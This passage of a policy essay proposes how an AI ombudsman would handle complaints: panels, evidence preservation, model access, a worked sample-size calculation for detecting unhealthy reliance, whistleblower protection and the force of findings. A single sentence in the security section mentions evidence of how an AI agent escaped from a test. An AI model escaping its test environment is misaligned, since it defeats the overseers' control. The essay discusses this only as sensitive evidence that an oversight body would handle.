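A mixed panel could help with those. A former AI researcher might decide a case together with a clinician and a consumer lawyer, who would notice different things in the same conversation log. But the others may defer to the only member who understands the training records. A hard case should therefore have two technical members from different backgrounds, who write down their reasons in enough detail for another expert to check. Kalkar and colleagues also borrow from forensic laboratories the idea of slipping simulated cases into the ordinary work. If former employees regularly missed faults that other investigators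 found, the body would have evidence of the problem.

The body could also borrow technical staff for a single investigation. Academics on secondment would keep their university careers and so have less reason to please a provider, although some depend on AI companies for research funding. The AI Security Institute could also lend staff, but it relies on the companies' cooperation to see their models, and its staff might worry that it would lose access after a harsh finding. Engineers seconded from the companies would know the most about current systems but have the clearest conflict of interest, since they would soon return to their employers. They could explain how a system works but should have no say in the findings.

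Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that no rules can ensure complete independence, and aim to make the remaining dependence smaller and easier to see. A review body could do this by telling both sides, before an inquiry begins, where each investigator has worked and what shares they hold. If the patient in Leeds learned that her investigator had left the provider 18 months earlier, she could object while it was still easy to assign someone else.

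## How an investigation would run

Independent investigators would still need legal powers to get from a complaint to a finding. None of the proposals for an AI ombudsman sets out a full procedure, so the ten steps here are illustrative, though most have a precedent in an existing institution.

The most detailed precedent is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission may examine general-purpose AI models and what obligations it has to a provider it might fine. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An ombudsman would not fine anyone but would need much of the same access. Brundage and colleagues offer another template, specifying what an auditor should see and do at each of four levels of assurance.

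| Step | Power the body would need | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | To receive complaints, and tips from insiders | The EU AI Office's complaints and whistleblower tools |
| Admissibility | To decide what falls within its remit | Existing ombudsmen |
| Triage | To decide how deeply to investigate, and to open inquiries itself | The public ombudsmen of Wales and Northern Ireland |
| Preservation | To order a provider to keep records and copies of models | Court orders in lawsuits |
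| Records and models | To demand documents, logs and working access | Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act |
| Testing | To run its own tests without the provider watching | The Commission's power to have a provider's logging switched off |
| Interviews | To summon staff and protect those who talk | Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, for the summons |
| Reply to draft findings | To set a deadline, and to go ahead if the provider misses it | The EU's minimum of 21 days |
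| Publication | To publish without anyone's permission | The Venice Principles |
| Follow-up | To require a formal response and reopen a case | Replies to the NTSB; the EU's power to reopen proceedings |

### Intake and rising complaint numbers

A good complaint form would be short. Complainants would state which product they used, what happened and when, how the provider responded, and what they want done. Anyone complaining about a conversation could attach a copy.

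The body should expect many complaints. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 in 2025, 54% more than the year before, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). Her office attributed part of the rise to AI tools that had suggested the ombudsman to people looking for help with the EU administration. The tools evidently sent some people to the wrong place, since the office has hired an AI officer and set up a taskforce to reduce complaints outside its mandate. Inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492, so the ratio of inquiries to complaints fell from about 18% to about 14%.

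*Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), from New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman, reports that investigators are seeing more complaints that appear to come from AI, though it gives no figure. AI can help people express a concern, but it can also obscure the point with trivial details and add false information. The Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, finds that some of these complaints lack focus and take a long time to progress.

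The largest numbers come from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of 2024 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). The bureau blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for the increase. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that the researcher Chris Schmitz instead attributes a fivefold rise by September 2026 to ordinary people using AI to file. Chen's article is secondhand and doesn't explain how Schmitz ruled out abuse. Both explanations may be partly right, since credit repair firms can use AI too.

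A review body should not reject a complaint just because AI wrote it. Someone who is ill or struggles with written English may need the help, and people complaining about a chatbot will often have access to one. The body could ask for something that only a user would have, such as a receipt or an account number. This would be easier for one genuine complainant to provide than for a firm filing thousands of complaints, although a determined firm could open free accounts in bulk.

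Software could also group near-identical complaints and summarise long ones. The European Ombudsman is exploring AI for summaries but does not let it take decisions. The Ethics and Integrity Commission praises an AI assistant that England's local government ombudsman has introduced. An ombudsman for AI systems would also need a rule against using a provider's model to summarise complaints about that provider's chatbot.

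### Admissibility and triage

A case officer would then check that the complaint concerned transparency, user dependency or system integrity, and that the complainant had already given the provider a few weeks to respond. The officer could waive the wait if someone was in danger or the provider was about to delete the logs. Complainants would not have to identify a law that the provider had broken, although they must when they use the AI Office's tool. If the officer rejected a complaint, the complainant should get written reasons and the name of a body that could help.

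At triage, the officer would decide how much work each accepted complaint should receive, based on how serious the harm was, how many people it might affect, how soon the evidence would disappear and whether anyone else could establish the facts. In the Leeds case, comparing the system prompts and version history with the provider's release notes might be enough, and could take a few weeks.

Testing a model costs far more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These audits cover much more than one complaint, so an ombudsman's tests should be cheaper, but the ombudsman could still run only a few large tests each year. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*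 that even the European Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before it gained its new powers.

The review body should not set its priorities by the number of complaints alone. A campaign can produce a thousand complaints in a week about a change in a chatbot's tone, while one nurse may be the only person to have noticed that a chatbot gives the wrong doses.

### Inquiries without a complaint

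Some problems lead to no complaints, or to scattered complaints that nobody connects. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's review of British ombudsmen grew out of a 2025 report on missed warning signs in public bodies. The scandals behind that report included Horizon, in which the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters because of errors in its accounting software. Each case could look like one person's dishonesty or bad arithmetic. An investigator who saw many cases and could open an inquiry without a complaint would have had a better chance of suspecting the software.

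The Commission thinks such powers help people who cannot easily complain. These might include a teenager who relies on a chatbot and has nobody else to talk to. But it also warns that ombudsmen could do their ordinary work worse if they diverted resources to grand ideas.

An AI ombudsman would be especially open to that temptation, because there is always another alarming story about AI. It could limit the risk by capping own-initiative investigations at, say, a fifth of its budget and publishing a specific question at the start of each. An investigator can finish answering "Did this update change how the chatbot responds when people try to leave?" but not "Is this company's chatbot good for society?"

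The body would also need to hear about incidents promptly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The scheme covers only threats to national security, so it would not require providers to report that a companion app had become harder for users to leave.

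### Preserving the evidence

The investigator should order the provider to keep the evidence before asking detailed questions. For the Leeds complaint, the order would cover the patient's conversation log, the system prompts and version history for that week, the approval records and a working copy of each model version. If the cause might be an intruder or an employee, the order would also cover sign-in records and staff messages.

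*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam for rules on how to halt a system. Only seven contained binding requirements, and none fully specified what the operator must preserve after a halt. Perez argues that supervisors and independent evaluators should have an enforceable right to the evidence that a decision to stop a system depends on. An ombudsman would need the same right when investigating an ordinary complaint, where the system is still running and the next routine update may overwrite the version the complaint concerns.

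An order to preserve evidence must not delay urgent repairs. OpenAI lost evidence when it rebuilt its server in July, but leaving the server alone for investigators' convenience would have been wrong. The provider should copy the evidence first and repair the system immediately afterwards. If copying would take too long, it should make the repair and record what it changed and why.

Privacy law may conflict with keeping logs for an investigation. Users have a good claim to have intimate conversations deleted when they ask, and one stranger's complaint should not suspend that right for millions of people. The body could order the provider to keep the complainant's log and a limited random sample of others. The order should lapse after a few months unless the investigator justifies an extension.

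The Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider broke the AI Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. An ombudsman should pass such cases to a regulator, since shutting down a product is a much bigger step than asking someone to keep a file.

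### Access to records and models

An investigator would normally start with documents, because reviewing them takes fewer resources than testing a system and helps show what to test. The EU's AI Office began the same way. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

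If documents are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Under the new regulation, access can include the source code, the trained parameters, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach.

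Few complaints would justify all of that. To find out whether a chatbot's advice on insulin had changed, an investigator could ask the old and new versions the same question several hundred times each, because their answers normally vary. If the old version gave no dangerous answers in 200 attempts, its true rate of dangerous answers to that question would probably be below 1.5%. Ortega notes that researchers cannot yet reliably extract a model's reasons for an answer from its internal workings, so access to the parameters would mainly help investigators choose better tests.

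Investigators would also have to test the right system. Brundage and colleagues warn that the same model can behave differently with another system prompt, search tool, memory feature or filter, and that a company's best-behaved product may not represent its others. An investigator who tested the model alone could miss the cause in Leeds. At the second level of assurance Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that they were testing the model customers were using.

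The provider should not be able to watch the tests, because it could learn the questions and train the model to pass. The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as is necessary to protect them. But the investigators should keep their own log so that someone could trace a leak or a mistake.

A provider might refuse access, particularly if it had no office in the country. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. An ombudsman could report that the provider had withheld its version history and that the most likely explanation was an undisclosed change. This should be a last resort, because an adverse inference is weaker than evidence and a small firm may simply have kept poor records.

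### Testing whether an update increased unhealthy reliance

Suppose a charity in Cardiff runs a helpline for lonely people. Since a March update to a companion chatbot, more callers have said they cannot sleep without talking to it. A former employee of the chatbot's provider tells the charity that the share of conversations showing unhealthy reliance rose from 0.15% to 0.30% after the update. The provider denies this. The lower figure matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users with heightened emotional attachment, but the figures in this invented case are shares of conversations, not users.

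The investigator should first write down what counts as unhealthy reliance, how many conversations to sample and what result would count as a rise. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance, because people who have already seen the results may choose the definition that suits them. A clinician might suggest counting only conversations in which users say they tried to stop using the chatbot and could not, or that they gave up sleep, work or other people for it.

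A small sample can easily miss cases this rare. If the true rate is 0.15%, the chance of finding at least one case in a random sample of *n* conversations is 1 − 0.9985ⁿ. With 500 conversations, the chance is 53%, so an investigator who found nothing would have learned very little. The chance reaches 95% at about 2,000 conversations.

A single case would show that the problem existed, but not that it had grown. To compare two periods, researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. They also commonly use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which allows a 5% risk of reporting a rise or a fall when nothing has changed. The standard approximation for the number of conversations needed from each period is:

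*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0015 × 0.9985 + 0.0030 × 0.9970] ÷ (0.0030 − 0.0015)² ≈ 15,600

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With samples of this size, the investigator would expect about 23 cases from before the update and 47 from after it.

That makes 31,200 private conversations, too many for people to read. The investigator could use a classifier, software that flags likely cases. Suppose it flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of the other conversations (its specificity).

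| In 15,600 conversations | Before the update (0.15%) | After the update (0.30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 23 | 47 |
| Real cases flagged | 21 | 42 |
| False alarms | 156 | 156 |
| All flags | 177 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 21% |

At the lower rate, only about 12% of the flags would be right. The classifier is fairly accurate, but there are so many ordinary conversations that mistakes on 1% of them far outnumber the real cases.

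People would therefore have to check every flag. Otherwise, a doubling of real cases would appear as a rise from 177 flags to 198, which the provider could easily attribute to chance. To detect the difference from flags alone, the investigator would need about 104,000 conversations from each period. If people checked the flags, about 17,400 from each period would be enough. This is slightly more than 15,600 because the classifier misses a tenth of the cases. The reviewers would read about 420 conversations across both periods.

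Suppose they confirmed 24 cases from before the update and 46 from after it. That is a 1.9-fold rise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.1. A fair finding would be that unhealthy reliance had risen, and that the former employee's claim of a doubling was plausible but not certain.

The provider could still dispute the cause. For example, it might have run an advertising campaign in March that attracted lonelier people. If it had released the update gradually to randomly chosen users, the investigator could avoid this problem by comparing users who had the update with users who did not yet have it. The provider might also point out that the calculation treats every conversation as independent. If a few heavy users accounted for most of the cases, the investigator would need a larger sample or a limit of one conversation per person.

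The classifier might also work less well on the new version's style of conversation. The investigator could check this by testing the classifier on conversations in both styles that clinicians had already labelled.

### Private conversations, trade secrets and security

Reading 420 conversations would still be a serious intrusion, because the people in them have not complained and may never learn that a stranger read their messages. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries, unlike monitoring a model's training, directly affects users' privacy, and that the law on query monitoring is underdeveloped.

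Asking users for permission would be most respectful, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused, and the most dependent users might be the least willing. A workable compromise is to run the classifier on the provider's own computers, so that unflagged conversations never leave them. The provider would remove names and account details from the flagged ones, and two reviewers would read them on a secure machine that cannot export text. The charity would see only the totals. Some users would still be identifiable from what they wrote, so the reviewers would need a strict legal duty of confidence and a deadline for deleting their copies.

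The provider might tamper with a classifier running on its own computers, so the investigator could plant test cases to check that it was working. Newer technology might eventually let both sides keep their secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software from the group OpenMined for this purpose, using chips that isolate the data they are processing, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

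Trade secrets are easier to handle because companies already share them with auditors and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms", where a few named people can examine confidential material but not take it away. The European Commission can require anyone who supplies a document to mark the secret parts and provide a version without them. An ombudsman would need the same power, along with the right to reject excessive claims. For example, a provider could reasonably keep its training method secret, but not the date it changed a model.

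Some valuable evidence would also be dangerous, such as exactly how an agent escaped from a test. The body could show each expert only the part they needed, at the provider's premises if necessary. One senior official with security clearance would still have to see everything to judge whether the parts fitted together.

### Interviews and protected disclosures

Records show what a company did, but not always why. The files for the Cardiff case might contain an approval for the March update and no mention of reliance. Only interviews could reveal whether nobody had thought of reliance or somebody had raised it and been overruled. Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance includes interviews with staff from safety, security, policy and product teams to compare the company's written rules with how people made decisions.

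Staff may reasonably fear the consequences of answering. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give very different accounts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI accuses the three of a "breach of trust". It says that an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not given details publicly.

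The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers fear that what OpenAI has said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

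The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company may legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, even someone who works on safety, but it could also use a vague confidentiality rule against an employee who has embarrassed it. An investigator would want to see the policy, the messages to METR and how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar material. An employment tribunal or court would decide whether the dismissals were lawful. The ombudsman would examine whether the dismissals had deprived its inquiry of witnesses or frightened others into silence.

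The case also shows a weakness in the usual idea of a protected disclosure. A law that protected only people who reported wrongdoing to the review body would not protect an engineer who answered an outside evaluator's technical question without alleging any wrongdoing. Protection should therefore cover truthful answers to the body and to any expert working for it, whether or not the answers turn out to matter.

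Insiders should not have to copy files to be believed. An employee could tell the body that a test report exists and roughly where the company keeps it, and the body could then demand the report under its own powers. That would spare the employee an accusation of theft and give the investigator an original document. If only a few people knew about the report, the investigator should request a wider set of documents so that the request did not help identify the employee.

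### The provider's reply to draft findings

The provider should see the draft findings before anyone publishes them, because investigators make mistakes. They may have misread a version number or not known about a notice sent by email. Under the European Commission's regulation, a provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing, and the Commission does not have to consider late replies. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading.

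The provider can also ask to see the evidence against it, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom the provider has named to the Commission in advance can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for internal papers and certain other confidential ones. They may not pass the contents to their client. An ombudsman could use this arrangement in a dispute between a chatbot's provider and the company that supplies its model, since each would want to hide documents from the other.

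Complainants have weaker rights under the EU rules. If a company that builds on someone else's model complains, the Commission must hear from it before closing the resulting proceedings, but the regulation gives ordinary users no equivalent right. An ombudsman should show the complainant the draft as well, with any secrets removed. The patient in Leeds might know that the chatbot's tone changed on Monday, which would rule out an update on Tuesday as the cause.

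A provider could easily use its right to reply to negotiate over the report. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct errors and add context at set points, and keep its response on record so that readers could see how the auditors dealt with it. The ombudsman could also list every substantive change between the draft and the final report, so that if a provider got "misled" softened to "could have been clearer", the public would see the change.

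### Finding facts and naming fault

In aviation, the NTSB investigates without assigning blame and leaves rule-making to the FAA. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide mistakes, and a mechanic who admits to skipping a check may help prevent another crash. Ortega draws on this system but would let one agency both investigate an AI incident and require providers to make changes. Engineers might be more guarded with investigators who could order their company to rebuild a product.

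The argument against blaming individuals may be stronger in AI investigations than in aircraft investigations. Much of the useful evidence consists of doubts that staff wrote down, such as the testers' remarks that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. If investigators used these notes to blame staff for not objecting more forcefully, staff would stop writing them. Blaming one employee for an unauthorised edit can also let a company avoid explaining why a single employee was able to make it.

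But complainants want to know whether anyone was at fault. The woman in Leeds, who spent two nights in hospital, would probably find a report on "contributing factors" evasive. She may want an apology, which means little if nobody accepts responsibility. Fault also affects the remedy, because a provider that could not have foreseen the harm owes her less than one that ignored a warning.

An ombudsman cannot adopt the aviation rule in full, because its job includes deciding whether an organisation acted wrongly, but it could adopt the rule's protection for witnesses. If the provider was at fault, the ombudsman would say so in its report and identify the decision that went wrong, but it would not normally name the staff involved. The law would prevent anyone from using an employee's interview to discipline or sue that employee, except for lying to the investigator or destroying evidence. Senior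 executives should have less anonymity, because they decide how much testing the company does.

Some complainants would still be dissatisfied, and some engineers would keep quiet to protect their employer. If an accident killed or badly injured someone, a separate investigator that never assigned blame might learn more. The ombudsman could wait for the investigator's factual report before deciding on fault, though the family might have to wait a year or two.

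### Publication and follow-up

The body would have to decide whether to publish complaints as they arrive or only its findings. Publishing early would help users and journalists notice when hundreds of people describe the same fault, but the accusations might be false. In August 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that it would stop publishing complainants' own accounts because they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Complaints are one-sided, but withholding all the accounts also makes shared faults harder for outsiders to notice.

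An AI ombudsman could publish monthly totals by product and type of complaint, alongside each product's number of users. Without user numbers, the most popular chatbot would nearly always look the worst. The ombudsman could publish complainants' personal stories after the investigation ended, but would need their consent.

The final report should state what the investigators examined, what the provider refused to show them and how confident they are. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary or redacted version and send the full text to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. In the Cardiff case, the public version could include the definition of unhealthy reliance, the sample sizes, the 24 and 46 confirmed cases and the confidence interval. None of these would identify a user or reveal how the provider trained its model.

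Each finding should also include the model version and date, because it may not hold for the next release. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. An ombudsman's finding from March would still be true of the version it covered, but a shopper comparing chatbots in October should be able to see that it described an older version.

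Follow-up would begin with a deadline for the provider to say what it will do. If the provider claimed to have fixed the March update, the investigator could repeat the test with the same definition and a fresh sample. A large provider might accumulate 17,400 conversations within minutes, but a small companion app with 5,000 a week would need almost a month. The European Commission can reopen a closed case if it learns that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, and an ombudsman should be able to do the same. If another insider later showed that the provider had removed the worst conversations before the investigator drew the sample, the ombudsman would need to withdraw its finding and start again from the preserved logs.

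## What force the findings would have

A provider could read the final report on the Leeds complaint, disagree with it and carry on as before. The consequences would depend on how much force the founding law gave the body's findings. Existing institutions have powers of four different strengths.

| Strength | Institution | What its target must do | If the target refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity alone | METR, when it reviews an AI company's safety report | Nothing | METR can publish its criticism, within the terms of its access |
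| Duty to respond with reasons | European Ombudsman | Send a detailed reply to a recommendation within three months | She can criticise the refusal and report it to the European Parliament |
| Decisions that bind once the complainant accepts | UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Pay the award or put things right | The complainant can go to court to enforce the decision |
| Direct orders or fines | Ofcom | Obey the order or pay the fine | Ofcom can seek court orders that cut off the service's payments or block it in Britain |

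### How often organisations comply

The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* gives an overall acceptance rate of 72%. The rate covers cases closed in 2024 because EU institutions have up to six months to act on her suggestions. They accepted 89% of her proposed solutions to particular cases and 78% of her suggestions for improvement.

The report gives no separate acceptance rate for formal recommendations, which usually follow a finding of maladministration. But the overall rate, which covers all three kinds of proposal, is lower than the published rates for the other two. If the office calculated the figures on the same basis, institutions must have accepted fewer than 72% of its recommendations, and perhaps far fewer. They seem least willing to comply when the ombudsman has found them at fault.

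In one case, the European Commission refused a journalist's request for the social network X's assessment of the risks on its platform, without analysing whether it could release any of the document. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, recommended that the Commission carry out that analysis. It did not, and she criticised it publicly, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*.

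The acceptance rate also doesn't count slow successes. In 2016 the office investigated how the Commission dealt with tobacco lobbyists, and it kept returning to the subject. In 2025 Anjinho praised the Commission's new measures.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service relies less on persuasion, because firms must comply with any final decision the customer accepts. For complaints made since 1 April 2026, it can award up to £455,000 for a firm's conduct from April 2019 or later, and up to £205,000 for earlier conduct. A firm usually has 28 days to pay, after which it may owe interest at 8% a year, according to the Service's *Understanding compensation for financial loss*.

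The service judges complaints by what is "fair and reasonable", so it can rule against a firm that has obeyed the law. MoneySavingExpert (2026) reports that this test will change once Parliament has legislated. Under proposals the government published in 2025, a firm that had followed the financial regulator's rules on a matter would count as having acted fairly. If legislators went further and let an AI ombudsman rule against a provider only for breaking a rule, the patient in Leeds would probably lose, because hardly any rule requires a provider to warn users about a new model.

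### The women's state pension case

Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman can only recommend, and the government can reject an expensive recommendation, as it did in the dispute over women's state pensions. A 1995 law began raising women's state pension age from 60 to match men's. The ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to the roughly 3.5 million women affected, and in March 2024 recommended paying them £1,000 to £2,950 each. Financial Reporter's *Government rejects WASPI compensation bid for second time* gives the government's estimate of the cost as up to £10.3 billion.

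In December 2024 ministers accepted that the department had been at fault but refused to pay. According to IFA Magazine's *Victory for WASPI campaigners, as Ministers settle judicial review*, Liz Kendall, then the minister in charge, cited "logical errors" in the ombudsman's report and claimed that earlier notice would not have helped the women. The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) took the government to court. The department then admitted that officials had not shown Kendall relevant research from 2007, agreed to reconsider, and settled the case.

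Ministers reconsidered and refused compensation again on 29 January 2026. They apologised for a 28-month delay in sending the letters but argued that most of the women already knew about the change, according to Pensions Age's *Government rejects WASPI compensation again after revisiting original decision*. They said a compensation scheme "would not be the correct use of taxpayers' money" (Wilson, *WASPI compensation rejected again following fresh Government review*, 2026). In a written answer of 19 October, a minister simply referred back to the January decision (UK Parliament, *State Retirement Pensions*, 2026).

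WASPI has brought a second claim. In mid-August it was waiting for a judge to decide whether the claim could go ahead, according to WASPI's *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026). The group is paying for the case with donations and had raised about £104,000. The government expects to spend around £120,000 plus VAT, according to UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026). An ombudsman is supposed to spare people the cost of going to court, but these women have to pay for a lawsuit to challenge the refusal.

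### The Bradley judgment

English courts limit a minister's freedom to reject an ombudsman's findings. *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008) concerned workers who had lost much of their pensions when their employers' schemes failed. The Parliamentary Ombudsman had found that official leaflets were misleading about how safe such schemes were. The minister rejected that finding, and some of the workers sued.

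The Court of Appeal held that the ombudsman's findings do not bind ministers, but that a minister needs a cogent reason to reject one. Preferring his own view is not enough, even if that view is reasonable. The minister had no such reason to reject the finding about the leaflets, so the court ruled he had acted unlawfully. By then the government had promised much more generous help to people in failed schemes, which suggests political pressure had worked faster than the courts.

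Under *Bradley*, findings have more protection than recommendations. A minister who accepts a finding can still refuse the recommended remedy because of its cost, if the refusal is rational. Findings and recommendations are hard to separate in the WASPI case. Ministers accept that the letters were late but deny that the delay harmed most women, which comes close to rejecting the ombudsman's finding of injustice.

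The judgment would be little help against an AI company because it applies to ministers under public law, and a private provider could normally dismiss a finding for any reason or none. Legislators could write a similar rule into the review body's founding law, requiring the provider to accept each finding or publish specific reasons for rejecting it, with "we take a different view" not counting as a reason.

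### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts and gave it unusual power over the company. The Board began taking cases in October 2020. Meta pays for it through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back, and the trustees approve the Board's budget. But Meta chose the first trustees, and the Board would eventually run out of money if Meta stopped contributing.

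Users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and picks a few dozen. Its decision on a post is binding, and Meta must restore or remove the post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations within 60 days, but it may decline them.

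A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Oversight Board's rulings on posts, which bind Meta, and its recommendations, which do not. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left it up as newsworthy. The Board overruled Meta that June, and the company removed the video. The Board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, which would have mattered much more in the weeks before an election, but Meta declined.

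The Board itself counts how many of its recommendations Meta carries out. By late 2025 it had made more than 300, and it classed about three-quarters as fully implemented, partly implemented or in progress. Its staff check Meta's claims against published information or company data, which is better than taking Meta's word, and they keep a separate category for changes that Meta reports but has not demonstrated. But the Board has an interest in looking effective, and the three-quarters figure includes unfinished work. The count also gives every recommendation equal weight, whether it concerns a clearer notice to users or the suspension of a head of government's account.

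No statute requires Meta to obey its Oversight Board. If Meta defied a ruling on a post, the Board could do little except say so publicly. An AI company could set up a similar body and let it decide, for example, whether to restore a banned user's account. But the company would probably keep control of decisions about model design and retirement, which would produce many of the complaints about user dependency.

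### The European Ombudsman and AI standards

An AI case that ended in November 2026 shows what a public ombudsman can and cannot compel. Companies that follow the EU's official standards for high-risk AI systems will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those standards. They do not publish their minutes and do not have to name the experts involved. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the Commission was failing to make it open.

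In September, Anjinho sent the European Commission a list of questions and a list of documents she had decided to inspect (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied that it monitors the drafting and can refuse to endorse a finished standard, but has no power to interfere in the technical content. Seven of its officials attend the committee as observers. Its staff had already told the campaigners that they held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

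The Commission also supplied documents and information it had obtained from the standards organisations. In April 2026 Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring more transparency from them, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

The Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026, 14 months after she opened the inquiry. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. She encouraged the Commission to encourage the standards organisations to be more transparent, and made some suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the announcement published two days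 later, has a firmer title, but the Commission can still decline to act.

Anjinho could therefore get answers and documents from a public institution, but she could not order it to act, and she had no authority over the private organisations that kept the minutes. An AI review body would have an advantage over her because its remit would cover private providers directly.

Another of her AI inquiries ended much the same way. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the code of practice for general-purpose models seemed to excuse providers from some of the AI Act's requirements to record energy use. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Anjinho closed the case in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's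 objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)).

### Whether an AI body should have binding powers

People who want binding powers argue that organisations ignore recommendations when the stakes are high. The pensions case and Meta's response on Hun Sen both support this argument. Many recommendations about AI would be cheap to follow, such as apologising or giving notice when the model changes. But a companion app that removed the features that keep lonely people talking could lose a large part of its revenue. The owner of an obscure app might also care less about bad publicity than a minister who faces an election.

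Defenders of the traditional ombudsman reply that coercive powers make companies defensive. If a finding could lead to a fine, lawyers will check every answer first. The company would also be entitled to a more formal procedure, with access to the evidence and a right of appeal, so each complaint would take longer. Eventually the office would become another regulator, and complainants would lose the neutral investigator they were promised.

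The Financial Ombudsman Service weakens that side's case, because it has made binding decisions for more than 20 years and its investigators still settle most complaints informally. The possibility of a binding decision may even encourage firms to settle. But the service's awards mostly affect one firm and one customer, whereas an order to redesign a chatbot would affect millions of people who had no part in the case, including some who liked it as it was. An ombudsman has no good way to hear from them all.

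It would be sensible to make remedies for the individual binding and changes to the product only recommendations. If the patient in Leeds accepted the decision, the provider would have to apologise, refund her subscription and pay any compensation, up to a limit. The limit could be far below £455,000, which has to cover lost pensions and bad mortgages. Perhaps £10,000 would be enough for most complaints, and people with serious injuries could still go to court. If the body recommended giving every user advance notice of model changes, the provider could refuse, but it would have to publish its reasons.

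### Referral to a regulator

The ombudsman could also report a refusal to a body that can punish it. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, for example, an ombudsman scheme for banks, insurers and investment firms, must report serious breaches and systemic problems to regulators. It can then concentrate on complaints while the regulators decide whether to take enforcement action.

For AI, the founding law could let the body refer a case to the regulator if a provider rejected a finding without good reason or if the evidence suggested a breach of the law. The regulator should have to state within a set period, perhaps 90 days, whether it will act and why. Otherwise a referral could be overlooked among other tips. The body should send the regulator the provider's documents but withhold the staff interviews to protect witnesses.

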